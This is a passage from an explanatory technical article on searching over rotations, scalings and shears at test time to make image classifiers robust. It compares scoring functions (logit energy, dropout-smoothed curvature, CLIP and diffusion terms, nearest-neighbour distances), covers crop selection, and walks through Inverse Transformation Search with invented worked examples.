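# Searching over input transformations at test time: robustness gained and runtime paid in classifiers

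## Classifying an input after undoing its transformation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A network trained on upright handwritten digits may well mislabel a digit lying on its side, although the shape is the same. One way to correct this without changing the network is to rotate the picture. A program makes 17 copies of it, each turned by a different angle, and runs the network on every copy. It then judges from the outputs which copy looks most like the training digits and returns the label for that copy. The search happens at test time, when the finished network is in use and its parameters no longer change.

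*Tilt your Head* (Schmidt and Stober, 2024) uses 17 evenly spaced values by default. The number is odd so that one of the values is zero, which leaves an upright digit unchanged. When the values run from −180 to 180 degrees, they are 22.5 degrees apart, and the two end values are the same rotation, so there are 16 different images to compare. Whatever the digit's original angle, at least one of these images is within 11.25 degrees of upright.

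Rotating an image can easily make a classifier mislabel it. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, trained a small network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on a 1 in twelve successive rotations. The network classified the digit as 1 five times, then as 5 twice, then as 7 five times. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, trained a much larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with rotations of at most 10 degrees. It classified 97% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 58% on average over eight rotations spaced 45 degrees apart. One of those eight is no rotation at all, so the average over the other seven is about 52%. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those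 it was trained on.

### Orbits, invariance and canonical forms

Let x be a picture, g a transformation, and g·x the picture after applying g. The set of allowed transformations, G, should be a group, meaning that it contains the transformation that does nothing, it contains an inverse that undoes each transformation, and applying any two of its transformations in succession is equivalent to applying a single one in the set. Rotations about the centre form a group. The orbit of x is the set of all its transformed versions, {g·x : g in G}. For a digit under rotation, the orbit is the digit at every angle. A classifier f is invariant under G if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and every x, so that all pictures in an orbit get the same label.

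Canonicalization makes classification invariant, even when the classifier is not, by mapping every member of an orbit to one standard version before classifying it. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) requires that the mapping h satisfy h(g·x) = h(x) for every g, and that h(x) lie in the orbit of x. Because the classifier f receives only h(x), f(h(x)) is invariant for any f.

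To find the standard version by search, one needs a score E (most papers call it an energy), a number saying how untypical a picture looks to a model. Familiar pictures score low. Then

h(x) = (g*)^(-1)·x, where g* minimises E(g^(-1)·x) over all g in G.

Here g* is an estimate of the transformation that produced the picture, and its inverse undoes it. Each version g^(-1)·x that the search evaluates is a candidate. Schmidt and Stober maximise a confidence, which is equivalent after a change of sign. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022) introduced the formulation in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions* and proved the property that makes it attractive. The core of the proof takes two lines. Let x' = t·x be another member of the orbit of x.

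- The candidates for x' are g^(-1)·t·x for all g in G; since g^(-1)t runs through the whole group as g does, these are the same pictures as the candidates for x.
- The same set of pictures has the same lowest-scoring member, so h(x') = h(x), and therefore f(h(x')) = f(h(x)).

A score that gave every rotation of a picture the same value would be useless, because every candidate would tie. The argument also applies to transformations other than rotation. *Lost in Translation* (2024) applies the same idea to small camera shifts. A fixed function scores every crop of the picture, and the classifier receives only the highest-scoring one.

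The argument requires an exact, unique minimiser, and in practice this requirement fails in several ways. A minimum always exists when there are finitely many transformations, but it may not when there are infinitely many. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) gives a simple example in which the transformations multiply a point in the plane by any positive factor, and the score is the point's squared distance from the origin. Shrinking the point always lowers the score, so no factor gives the lowest value. Image programs avoid this by searching a bounded range of scalings. But a bounded range of scalings is not a group, so an input that arrives already enlarged has a different set of candidates from the original.

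Ties are a second difficulty. A plus sign looks the same after a quarter turn, so four angles tie for the lowest score. This tie is harmless because all four yield the same picture. If two pictures that look different tie, the choice between them is arbitrary and the guarantee no longer holds. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that an off-the-shelf score does not rule out such ties. They give up the formal guarantee and check the results by experiment.

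The grid of rotations also makes the invariance approximate. A digit turned by 22.5 degrees has the same 17 candidates as the upright one, apart from the blurring caused by redrawing pixels. But if the digit is turned by 10 degrees, its candidates are all 10 degrees away from those of the original, so the selected candidate will be a slightly different image. Schmidt and Stober therefore call this property pseudo-invariance.

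### Why a consistent answer can still be wrong

Invariance alone does not make a classifier accurate, since one that labels every picture "seven" is perfectly invariant. Canonicalization can also give invariance without accuracy if the classifier handles the standard version of the input badly. Mondal and colleagues found this problem with a different type of canonicalizer, in which a small trained network predicts the angle directly instead of searching for it. If the network turns pictures upside down relative to the orientation the classifier handles well, accuracy drops sharply. When they trained the network only to reduce classification errors on CIFAR-10, its standard orientations for the test pictures were spread evenly around the whole circle. Each picture had its own fixed orientation, but most of these orientations were unhelpful to the classifier.

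What would make the consistent answer a better answer? Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, state three conditions:

1. The orbit contains at least one familiar version of the input, meaning one that resembles the training data.
2. The score ranks familiar versions below unfamiliar ones.
3. The classifier does best on familiar inputs.

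If the first two hold, the search returns a familiar picture. If the third holds as well, accuracy is likely to rise.

The third condition is the safest, and the CIFAR-10 figures above are an example of it. The first depends on the user guessing the right set of transformations. A photograph that is both sideways and badly underexposed may have no familiar version among its rotations, and searching more angles will not help. Lindner and colleagues assume that G contains whatever may have happened to the input, which is reasonable for a scanner that receives pages at odd angles but much less so for a camera outdoors.

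Most of the doubt concerns the second condition. In *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) plotted a score taken from a digit classifier while they rotated a single MNIST digit. The score was low around the likely orientations, as hoped, but it also had many small dips between them, so a search for the lowest score can choose the wrong orientation. Lindner and colleagues report that canonicalizing pictures that were already well aligned lowers accuracy on them, since the search can replace a good picture with a worse one.

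Even all three conditions together are not quite enough, because the method also assumes, without stating it, that the allowed transformations never change the class. A 6 turned upside down becomes a familiar 9. The score may rank this version lowest, and the classifier then labels it confidently but incorrectly. For this reason, Schmidt and Stober removed the 9s in all their MNIST experiments. A better score would not help, because an invariant classifier gives one label to each orbit, and a 6 and a 9 can share an orbit. Whether a transformation changes the class depends on the classes involved. *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (Singhal, Esteves and colleagues, 2023) cites the example of fine-grained recognition, where invariance to rotation can help with flowers and hurt with animals.

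### The two ways to get invariance during training

Data augmentation and equivariant architectures are older alternatives to search at test time. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training pictures to the training set, so that the network learns to give every copy of a picture the same label. An equivariant architecture constrains the network's layers so that turning the input changes the internal features predictably, and a final pooling step then discards the angle. With both methods, the designer must choose the transformations before training, and handling them adds computation to training, but classifying an input then takes roughly one pass through the trained network. Search needs no training, but it repeats its extra computation for every input.

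Several papers on test-time search cite as their inspiration human mental rotation, in which people take longer to recognise an object the further it is from its usual orientation. The likeness is loose, because a program that tries 17 fixed angles takes the same time whatever the angle of the input.

### Three procedures that share the name Monte Carlo

"Monte Carlo" is a general term for methods that rely on random draws, and in this literature it refers to three procedures that require different amounts of computation.

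Monte Carlo dropout varies the network while keeping the image fixed. Dropout randomly switches off units of a network during training. Gal and Ghahramani kept it on after training, ran the network several times on the same input, and averaged the outputs. The spread of the outputs also gives a measure of the model's uncertainty. In a search over transformations, the purpose is to get a steadier score for each candidate. Schmidt and Stober used M = 50 passes per candidate in their experiments.

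Random sampling of transformations does the reverse, keeping the network fixed and changing the picture. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018) repeatedly draws a transformation from an assumed distribution and estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) does the same for traffic maps, replacing an integral over all transformations with an average over independent draws. Kim and colleagues favour transformations that lead to familiar pictures by treating the score as defining a probability, proportional to e^(−E(g^(-1)·x)) times a correction for how much the transformation stretches the space. In practice they then keep the lowest-scoring draw, which is close to minimising the score. Unlike another dropout pass, which only refines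 the score of an existing candidate, each draw adds a new one.

Monte Carlo tree search comes from game playing. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trace it to two papers of 2006 on the board game Go. The algorithm builds a tree of possible sequences of decisions and repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

- Selection walks down from the root through the part of the tree already in memory, choosing a branch at each level. A common rule, which *Latent Visual Diffusion Reasoning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes, weighs branches that have done well against branches with few visits.
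- Expansion adds one or more new nodes where the walk ends.
- Simulation plays on from a new node, often with random choices, to an end state or a depth limit, and records the result.
- Backup carries that result to the root and updates the estimated value of every node on the path. (Papers usually call this backpropagation; it has nothing to do with the gradient calculation of the same name.)

The search thus uses the results of earlier rounds to choose where to look in later ones, which takes extra time. In language-model reasoning, *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) reports that Monte Carlo tree search takes more computation time than simpler methods such as beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial answers at each step, but is also more accurate.

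Schmidt and Stober search a tree of transformations in a single pass down its levels, keeping the best few candidates at each. They score the nodes with Monte Carlo dropout, but the method is not Monte Carlo tree search because it does not simulate continuations or pass values back to the root. Its settings therefore determine the amount of computation in advance.

### Counting forward passes

Runtime can be measured in forward passes, where one pass is one evaluation of a network on one input. Ordinary classification takes one pass, and a search that evaluates N candidates with M passes each takes N × M. Searching 17 rotations therefore takes 17 passes with a single pass per candidate, or 850 with Schmidt and Stober's 50 dropout passes, for one family of transformations. If the score comes from the classifier's own outputs, the search has already produced the winning candidate's label, so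 no further passes are needed.

Counting forward passes is a fair way to compare runtime only when the network stays the same. Singhal and colleagues score candidates with CLIP, a large model that matches pictures to text, and with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that they find usually needs 5 to 10 steps per candidate. A pass through either model takes much more computation than a pass through a small digit classifier. Mondal and colleagues' small trained canonicalizer, by contrast, added 7.3% to the running time of a large image-segmentation model, far less than one extra pass through the large model would add. However, the canonicalizer had to be trained first, which search avoids.

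The electricity bill depends on the total number of forward passes, but latency, the time until the answer arrives, also depends on how many passes run at once. A graphics processor can handle many inputs in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani point out that dropout passes can run concurrently, so averaging over them need take no longer than a single pass. Schmidt and Stober's program evaluates its candidates in parallel but runs the dropout passes one after another. By their account, the number of candidates per level therefore does not affect the running time, while the number of dropout passes multiplies it. In the example with 850 passes, the wait is closer to 50 passes than to 850, provided that all 17 candidates fit on the processor at once. They may not fit on a smaller device, or on a server already busy with other users' pictures, and the wait then moves closer to 850 passes.

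## How a candidate transformation is scored

The score must rank familiar versions of a picture below unfamiliar ones, but the search never compares two different pictures. Kim and colleagues point out that adding any amount that is constant across an orbit therefore does not affect which version the search picks. For example, a score may rate every 8 as less typical than every 1, and the search can still find the right angle for both. Scoring accurately within one orbit is much easier than modelling all pictures, so a network built for another purpose may be good enough.

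### Logit energy and its false minima

The cheapest source of a score is the classifier itself. Before it computes probabilities, it produces one unrestricted number for each class, called a logit. If f(y|x) is the logit of class y for picture x, the logit energy is

E(x) = −log Σ_y exp f(y|x).

The largest logit usually dominates the sum, so the energy E is roughly minus the largest logit. For example, logits of 6, 0 and 0 give an energy of −6.005. Computing the score requires no stored data, second network or tuning.

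Low energy does not always mean a confident prediction. Logits of 6, 0 and 0 have an energy of −6.005, and the classifier assigns the first class a probability of 99.5%. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 have a lower energy, −6.10, but the classifier assigns each class a probability of one third. A search that minimizes energy would choose the transformation that produces the second set of logits.

Training does little to prevent this. The usual training loss for a picture x of class y equals −f(y|x) − E(x). Adding a constant c to every logit lowers the first term by c and raises the second by c, so the energy falls but the loss stays the same. Training therefore controls the differences between logits but does not directly control their common level, which can be arbitrary on pictures unlike the training data.

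Schmidt and Stober found false minima of this sort in practice. Images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, can have low energy when rotated by 90 degrees. Images can also have low energy when scaled until they become a few coarse pixels or vanish from the frame. The scaling minima are more awkward for a search, since there is always a more extreme scaling to try.

Lindner and colleagues compared random-walk searches on MNIST that were confined to the permitted range of scalings and shears with searches that could leave it. With logit energy as the score, confining the search gave significantly better accuracy, even at 480 evaluations per picture. With a score that measures distance to training examples, the gap was small. They infer that logit energy probably fails to rise as transformations become extreme. In a further test with logit energy, a range too narrow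 to undo the distortions completely gave better accuracy than one that contained the exact inverses. Accuracy with logit energy therefore depends partly on the search limits to exclude bad transformations.

Running the same search with different scores can show how much accuracy is lost to the score rather than the search. Kim and colleagues ran five search methods with each of two scores, on MNIST digits distorted by mixtures of rotation, scaling, shear and shift. Their classifier labelled 99.35% of undistorted digits correctly and 55.48% of distorted ones. One score was the plain logit energy above. The other came from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. The autoencoder gives a lower bound on the log-probability of a picture, and the score is minus that bound. This score requires training a separate model on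 clean digits.

| Search method | Accuracy with logit energy (%) | Accuracy with autoencoder score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion sampling (Kim and colleagues) | 82.64 | 96.95 |
| Gradient descent (*Lie Algebra Canonicalization*) | 73.79 | 94.38 |
| Bayesian optimisation (Singhal and colleagues) | 66.97 | 86.38 |
| Langevin sampling (noisy steps down the slope of the score) | 53.98 | 74.72 |
| Tree search (Schmidt and Stober) | 67.18 | 45.97 |

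Four of the five methods gained between 14 and 21 points when the score changed from logit energy to the autoencoder's, about the same as the gap between the best and third-best searches under logit energy. The tree search lost 21 points and finished below the unaided classifier. One possible cause is that it corrects one kind of distortion at a time, and the autoencoder may still give a bad score to a digit with the right angle but the wrong shear. Kim and colleagues conjecture that searches that jump around the range, like the tree search, are less affected by irregularities in logit energy than searches that follow its slope. If so, the ranking of scores depends on which search uses them.

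### Averaging, smoothing and curvature

Schmidt and Stober keep the logit energy but do not rely on its value at a single candidate. Their repair treats the candidates as neighbouring points along the orbit and has three steps:

1. Run each candidate M times with dropout switched on and average the energies. Random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so 50 passes leave about a seventh of the scatter of a single pass.
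2. Smooth the averages along the orbit. Each candidate's value becomes a weighted average of its own value and those of its neighbours, with weights that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. This fills in narrow dips.
3. Compute the curvature at each candidate from its smoothed energy and those of its two neighbours: E(previous) − 2E(this one) + E(next). Curvature is large where the energy rises steeply on both sides. The selected candidate is the one with the largest curvature.

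In this invented example, the candidates are five rotations spaced 72 degrees apart around a full circle, so the last is a neighbour of the first. The picture is upright at 0 degrees. Four dropout passes at 144 degrees give energies of −10.6, −9.1, −10.9 and −9.4, which average −10. The table gives the averages for the other rotations. Smoothing gives each candidate a weight of 0.8 and each of its neighbours 0.1.

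| Rotation | Average energy | Smoothed energy | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −9 | −8.0 | 5.9 |
| 72° | −4 | −5.1 | −7.1 |
| 144° | −10 | −9.3 | 4.9 |
| 216° | −9 | −8.6 | 2.9 |
| 288° | −4 | −5.0 | −6.6 |

The smoothed value at 0 degrees is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.1 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−4) = −8.0, and the curvature there is −5.0 + 16.0 − 5.1 = 5.9. The lowest average energy is at 144 degrees, both before and after smoothing. Scoring by curvature gives the upright picture instead, because the energy rises steeply on both sides of it, while the false minimum is a broad trough covering two rotations.

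Curvature also helps when shrinking a picture makes it vanish. If the energy falls by the same amount at every step, the curvature is zero, so shrinking the picture further gives no advantage. The first and last scalings need separate treatment because each has only one neighbour.

The repair depends on true minima being sharp and false ones broad, and it fails easily. Changing the energy at 216 degrees from −9 to −6 narrows the trough, and 144 degrees is then chosen with a curvature of 6.7 against 6.2. The result also depends on the amount of smoothing. With the original energies but weights of 0.5 and 0.25, smoothing nearly flattens the dip at 0 degrees. Its curvature drops to −0.25, and 144 degrees is chosen with 1.75. A five-point grid is very coarse, and 17 points would leave more room between a true minimum and its neighbours, but the user would still have to choose a smoothing width.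 Averaging over dropout passes does not help, because if a sideways shirt has low energy in every pass, it also has low energy on average.

The classifier must also contain dropout, which many do not, and the candidates must lie on an ordered grid, because randomly drawn transformations have no natural neighbours.

### Scores from large pretrained models

Photographers mostly take upright, well-lit pictures, so models trained on photographs from the internet fit such pictures best. Singhal and colleagues turn this bias into a score in their method, FoCal. It adds a term from CLIP, the model that matches pictures to text, to a term from the image generator Stable Diffusion:

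E(x) = γ1 · E_CLIP(x) + γ2 · E_diff(x).

For the CLIP term, the program computes the similarity between the candidate and the name of every class, and then takes

E_CLIP(x) = α · (mean similarity) − β · (highest similarity),

with α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the classification experiments. The term is low when a picture matches one name much better than it matches the average name. Similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.11 give 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02, while three similarities of 0.30 give 0.15. Logit energy would rank the two pictures the other way round, so this version avoids the problem of pictures that resemble every class equally. It needs a list of class names, though the list can be crude. To compare daytime and night-time renderings of street scenes, Singhal and colleagues used the single word "street", and the CLIP term chose the daytime version in 91% of 2,000 pairs.

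The diffusion term uses what an image generator of this type learns in training, which is to remove noise. The program mixes the candidate x with random noise ε of known strength,

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The model then predicts the noise from x_t. The term is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise, averaged over several noise levels. If the picture under the noise is of a familiar kind, the model can separate the two more accurately, and the error is small.

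An image can score well on one term and poorly on the other. A blurred or oddly lit photo of a dog may still match the word "dog" well, and a sideways texture may look natural without matching any name. In an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, Singhal and colleagues measured how often each score picked the correct rotation and its average error in degrees.

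| Score | Correct rotation (%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP term only | 68.9 | 37.1° |
| Diffusion term only | 82.7 | 22.6° |
| Both | 89.5 | 13.5° |

For rotations like these, the program tries every allowed angle, so it always finds the lowest score and all errors come from the score itself. The typical mistake, calculated as the average error divided by the share of wrong choices, is between 119 and 131 degrees in all three rows. The combined score makes fewer mistakes, but they are about as large and leave the picture sideways or upside down.

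To save computation, Singhal and colleagues used only the CLIP term in their experiments on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. Their main classification results for rotation therefore use the weaker of the two terms. The ablation suggests that the full score would do better but require much more computation.

FoCal needs no training, but the weights in its score must be tuned. Singhal and colleagues chose them for each task by picking the combination that gave the highest accuracy on a small training or validation set. These weights vary so much that the score is hard to read as a general measure of how typical a picture is. In a test of colour correction, the coefficient of the diffusion term was −10. If the sign has its usual meaning in the formula, the search favoured candidates from which the generator removed noise less accurately.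 The median error in the estimated colour of the light was 6.4 degrees, against 1.3 for a specialised method. Singhal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to FoCal's search for typical lighting, which need not be neutral.

Singhal and colleagues also tested the method on 3D viewpoints. From one picture of an object, a generator called TRELLIS builds a 3D model, and the program renders it from 60 directions. The classifier then labels the lowest-scoring view. To test this, they ranked each object's possible input views by the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. With each object's lowest-ranked view as the input, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 62.0%.

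Most of that gain has little to do with the score. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the worst view with a random one of the 60 renderings, accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 61.6% when they chose the lowest-scoring rendering. The worst views were selected because the classifier fails on them, so almost any other view is an improvement. The score matters far more when the original view is good. On the best views, a random rendering gave 75.3% and the lowest-scoring one gave 93.3%.

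Selection had a similar effect on real video. Singhal and colleagues picked frames to which the classifier gave a probability below 0.3 for the correct class, and it labelled 5.7% of them correctly. Rotating the flat picture by a random angle raised accuracy to 38.8%, and FoCal raised it to 49.5%. Because random rotation is not a sensible way to canonicalize an image, the fair measure of the score in this test is FoCal's 10.7-point gain over random rotation.

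The set of test objects also makes the task easier. Singhal and colleagues removed objects that the classifier recognised in fewer than 10% of views or for which no single class clearly led, leaving 14,789 of 46,207. The filter was reasonable because many labels overlapped, such as tangerine and mandarin orange, but it also ensures that nearly every object has some view the classifier can recognise, which is the first of their three conditions for canonicalization to help.

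### Distance to stored training examples

Lindner and colleagues take their scores from out-of-distribution detection, a field concerned with recognising inputs that differ from the training data, usually so that a system can reject them. A detector of this kind already produces a number that is high for unfamiliar inputs, and a search can minimise it. They compared about twenty such scores on MNIST, handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST), sketches (TU Berlin) and 3D point clouds (ModelNet10). The scores fall into four families:

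- Logit scores use only the classifier's outputs. Besides logit energy, they include the highest probability, the highest logit and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.
- Rectification scores first change the activity inside the network, for example by capping unusually large values, and then compute a logit score.
- Prototype scores measure how far the candidate's features are from the average features of a class. Features are the numbers that an internal layer of the network produces for a picture.
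- Nearest-neighbour scores measure how far the candidate's features are from those of individual training pictures.

To prepare a nearest-neighbour score, one runs the training pictures through the classifier once and stores their features, φ(x_i). For each candidate, the program computes φ(x), finds the r closest stored examples and averages the distances:

E(x) = (1/r) · Σ dist(φ(x), φ(x_i)), summed over the r nearest examples.

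The distance can be Euclidean, based on the angle between the two vectors, or a mixture of both. A per-class version compares the candidate only with stored examples of the class the classifier currently predicts for it.

Distance-based scores did best on all four datasets: nearest neighbours on MNIST, per-class nearest neighbours on EMNIST, nearest neighbours with a mixed distance on ModelNet10, and per-class prototypes on the sketches. Rectification did not clearly improve on plain logit scores.

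Distances do better than energy, and the reason may be how the classifier's last layer computes each logit, as a weighted sum of features. If an unusual image produces features twice as large in the direction of some class, the logit for that class roughly doubles and the energy falls, even if those features are far from anything in the training set. The distance to stored examples rises in this case.

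The clearest comparison uses SI-Score, a benchmark in which objects cut out of ImageNet photographs appear at various angles on new backgrounds. Lindner and colleagues gave a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the same 17 rotations to choose from under each score. The classifier alone labelled 48.0% of the pictures correctly. Choosing rotations by logit energy took 17 passes per picture and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, to 48.3%, while choosing them by per-class nearest neighbours raised it to 60.7%. The network and the candidates were the same in both cases, so the 12.4-point difference is entirely due to the score.

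A score based on logits can still help on such pictures. On the same benchmark, Schmidt and Stober's method raised the accuracy of another network, a vision transformer, from 38.8% to 49.0%. The comparison of twenty scores leaves out dropout-based ones because many of its networks do not use dropout, so it gives no rank for the repaired energy. It also leaves out FoCal's score, and Lindner and colleagues suggest combining their scores with those of large pretrained models in future work.

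Accuracy depends on how a layer's features are summarised. Many systems average each feature over the whole picture, which discards where the feature occurred. With that summary, accuracy on SI-Score was 57.8%. The 60.7% came from averaging within each cell of a 3 × 3 grid, which keeps a rough layout, and then compressing the result to 4,096 numbers. Layout helps, as expected when the task is to tell which way up something is.

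Storing examples for nearest neighbours increased the MNIST classifier's storage from 18.7 to about 230 megabytes, whereas prototypes, which keep one average per class, added about 0.1 megabytes. Running time increased by less than 5% on SI-Score.

Per-class scores jump when the predicted class changes. If the prediction for a letter changes from N to Z, the program switches to a different set of stored examples, and the score may rise or fall. These jumps cause trouble for searches that follow the score's slope.

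A score that detects transformed pictures well can also work poorly for canonicalization. Lindner and colleagues tuned scores on EMNIST to separate transformed from untransformed pictures, but the resulting settings were not the best for the search. Detection compares different pictures against a common threshold, while the search compares versions of one picture and needs the correct version to have the lowest score. In the end they tuned the scores on the accuracy of the search. This requires labelled validation pictures with the expected distortions, so the method needs some preparation even though it needs no retraining.

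The classifier's features may limit the score, because deeper layers discard information that does not help to name the class, and some of that information may be useful for scoring. To test this, Lindner and colleagues trained separate networks to predict whether the classifier would label a candidate correctly, and used the prediction as a score. On EMNIST, these networks did better when given the image itself than when given features from the classifier's deeper layers.

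On transformed EMNIST characters, a trained score gave an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 56.1% for the best score that needed no training. On MNIST, the figures were 98.1% and 89.8%. Part of the difference comes from a wider search, because the trained scorer was a smaller network that evaluated about four times as many candidates for the same computation. A scorer can also learn to detect the slight blur that rotation leaves instead of the wrong angle. Lindner and colleagues countered this by applying tiny rotations and shifts to the untransformed training pictures as well, so that blur no longer distinguished them from the transformed ones.

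### A fixed score that needs no network

All the scores so far require at least one pass through a network for every candidate. *Lost in Translation* avoids this for small camera shifts with Robust Inference by Crop Selection. This method scores a crop with a dot product, multiplying each pixel by the corresponding number in a fixed filter and adding up the results. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 85 × 85 = 7,225 crops of 140 × 140 pixels. The method scores all of them and runs the classifier once, on the highest-scoring crop.

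One version of the filter responds to large blobs that stand out from their surroundings, which is a rough way of finding an object. The other consists of random numbers, and the score is the remainder after dividing the dot product by a constant. Although this second score doesn't measure whether a crop is familiar, it works because the same crop always receives the same value. If two slightly shifted pictures both contain the winning crop, the program will usually select it in both.

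One can calculate how often this succeeds. When a camera moves, some pixels leave the frame and others enter, so the two pictures do not contain exactly the same crops. Across all shifts of at most one pixel in any direction, there are 87 × 87 possible crops, and 83 × 83 of them appear in every shifted version. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be anywhere, it lies in the shared region with probability (83/87)², or 91%, and then no such shift can change the selection. In general, with L crop positions along each side and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the guarantee is

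((L − 2Δ)/(L + 2Δ))².

It drops to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels. Smaller crops raise L and strengthen the guarantee, but they contain less of the scene.

In practice a classifier often gives two different crops the same label, so the results are better than the bound. With DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, the random filter raised the share of photographs that kept their label under every one-pixel shift from 93.5% to 98.7%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. If the shift is cyclic, meaning that pixels leaving on one side re-enter on the other, the shifted pictures contain the same cyclic crops, so consistency is 100% for whole-pixel shifts.

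A random filter is good enough because DINOv2 handles a random crop only slightly worse than a central one. Any consistent choice works when nearly all the candidates are familiar. For rotations, most candidates are unfamiliar, and a random filter would choose an arbitrary orientation for each picture, as the trained canonicalizer of Mondal and colleagues did. According to the paper that introduced the method, larger camera shifts will probably also need a score that finds the meaningful part of the scene.

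## Inverse Transformation Search: a tree search with Monte Carlo scores

An image may be rotated, resized and slanted at once. Trying every combination of 17 values for each distortion would mean evaluating 17³ = 4,913 candidates. Inverse Transformation Search, Schmidt and Stober's algorithm, corrects the rotation first, then the size, then the slant, and after each stage keeps only the corrections that look best so far. If it keeps just one each time, it evaluates 17 + 17 + 17 = 51 candidates.

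### One kind of distortion per level

Each of these distortions multiplies the coordinates of every pixel by a 2 × 2 matrix. Rotation turns the picture about its centre, and scaling enlarges or shrinks it. Shearing slides each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height in the picture, which makes upright letters lean like italics. Together with shifts, these make up the affine transformations.

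The algorithm treats the unknown distortion as a product of one rotation, one scaling and one shear, and guesses these factors one at a time. The guesses form a tree with the input at its root and d = 3 levels below it. At each level, every surviving node gets n children, one for each of n evenly spaced values of that level's transformation. The algorithm scores the children with the averaged, smoothed and curvature-based energy described above, with its sign changed so that lower scores are better. It keeps at most k of them as hypotheses, each with a different predicted label.

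The user has to set limits for the scalings and shears, so some distortions may remain partly uncorrected, as Lindner and colleagues point out.

Schmidt and Stober print pseudocode for a single hypothesis. Extended to k hypotheses, it looks like this:

```
H = [no correction]
for level = 1 to d:
    C = []
    for each correction h in H:
        for each of the n values t at this level:
            c = h followed by undoing t
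            run the classifier M times, with dropout, on c applied to x
            record the average energy and the predicted label of c
        turn the n average energies into n scores
        add the n candidates to C
    H = []
    for each c in C, from lowest score to highest:
        if H has fewer than k members and none has c's label:
            add c to H
return the label of the lowest-scoring member of H
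```

The search scores all n children of a parent together because smoothing and curvature both need neighbouring values. The list H stores corrections rather than images, so the program can generate every candidate from the original pixels. Transforming an already transformed image would blur it a little more at every level.

Allowing only one hypothesis per label keeps near-duplicates from filling the list. A digit rotated by 22.5 degrees looks much like the same digit rotated by 45, and the classifier will often give both the same label and a similar score. Without this rule, two hypotheses could easily be neighbouring angles of the same wrong guess instead of different candidate labels for the image.

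Because the rule separates labels rather than transformations, the program discards the correct angle if a wrong angle with the same label scores better. The value k is only an upper limit on how many hypotheses survive at each level. When the classifier gives all the candidates at a level the same label, only one survives.

### A digit that changes its label at the last level

In this invented example, the input is a handwritten 7 that has been slanted, shrunk to about 70% of its size and rotated by 45 degrees. The search uses n = 3 values per level and k = 2 hypotheses. For simplicity, the score is the plain energy, without smoothing or curvature. Each cell gives the predicted label, with the score in brackets.

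| Level and starting point | First value | No change | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by −45°, 0° or 45°, from the input | 7 (−4.0) | 1 (−4.6) | 1 (−5.0) |
| Scale by 0.7, 1 or 1.4, from hypothesis A | 1 (−4.3) | 1 (−5.0) | 1 (−5.2) |
| Scale by 0.7, 1 or 1.4, from hypothesis B | 1 (−3.2) | 7 (−4.0) | 7 (−5.1) |
| Shear by −0.3, 0 or 0.3, from hypothesis A | 1 (−4.9) | 1 (−5.2) | 7 (−4.4) |
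| Shear by −0.3, 0 or 0.3, from hypothesis B | 7 (−7.4) | 7 (−5.1) | 2 (−3.9) |

At the first level, a rotation in the wrong direction, which makes the small, leaning 7 look like a 1, scores best and becomes hypothesis A. The unrotated picture scores second-best, but its label is also 1, so the program skips it. The third-best candidate, the rotation by −45 degrees, has the label 7 and becomes hypothesis B.

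Enlarging the picture improves the scores of both hypotheses. B improves more because it now shows a normal-sized 7 that merely leans, but A is still ahead by 0.1. At the last level, no shear improves A, but removing the slant from B produces an ordinary upright 7 with a score of −7.4, so the program returns the label 7. Schmidt and Stober call such a reversal a change of mind.

A search with k = 1 would have dropped B at the first level and returned the label 1. A search with k = 2 but without the rule on labels would have done the same, because it would have kept the two candidates labelled 1. Even the full procedure would have missed the correct answer if two other labels had scored better than B at the first level.

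### A beam search

Inverse Transformation Search is a beam search with Monte Carlo estimates of the score, not a Monte Carlo tree search. Lindner and colleagues classify it as coordinate descent, which minimises a function by adjusting one variable at a time, and they describe Schmidt and Stober's version as branching after the first variable.

In a board game, Monte Carlo tree search needs playouts, its simulated continuations, because a half-finished game has no result. In Inverse Transformation Search, every node is a complete picture that the program can score immediately. But that score can mislead, as it did in the example, because the right rotation may score poorly until the size and slant are also right. A playout would have tested each angle with a few random scalings and shears, and backing up would have credited the angle with the best result. Inverse Transformation Search does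 neither, and it can't recover a branch at a later level after dropping it from the list.

The dropout passes make the outcome partly random. If two candidates nearly tie for the last place in the list, two runs on the same picture may keep different candidates and end with different labels. More passes make this rarer.

### When distortions come off one at a time

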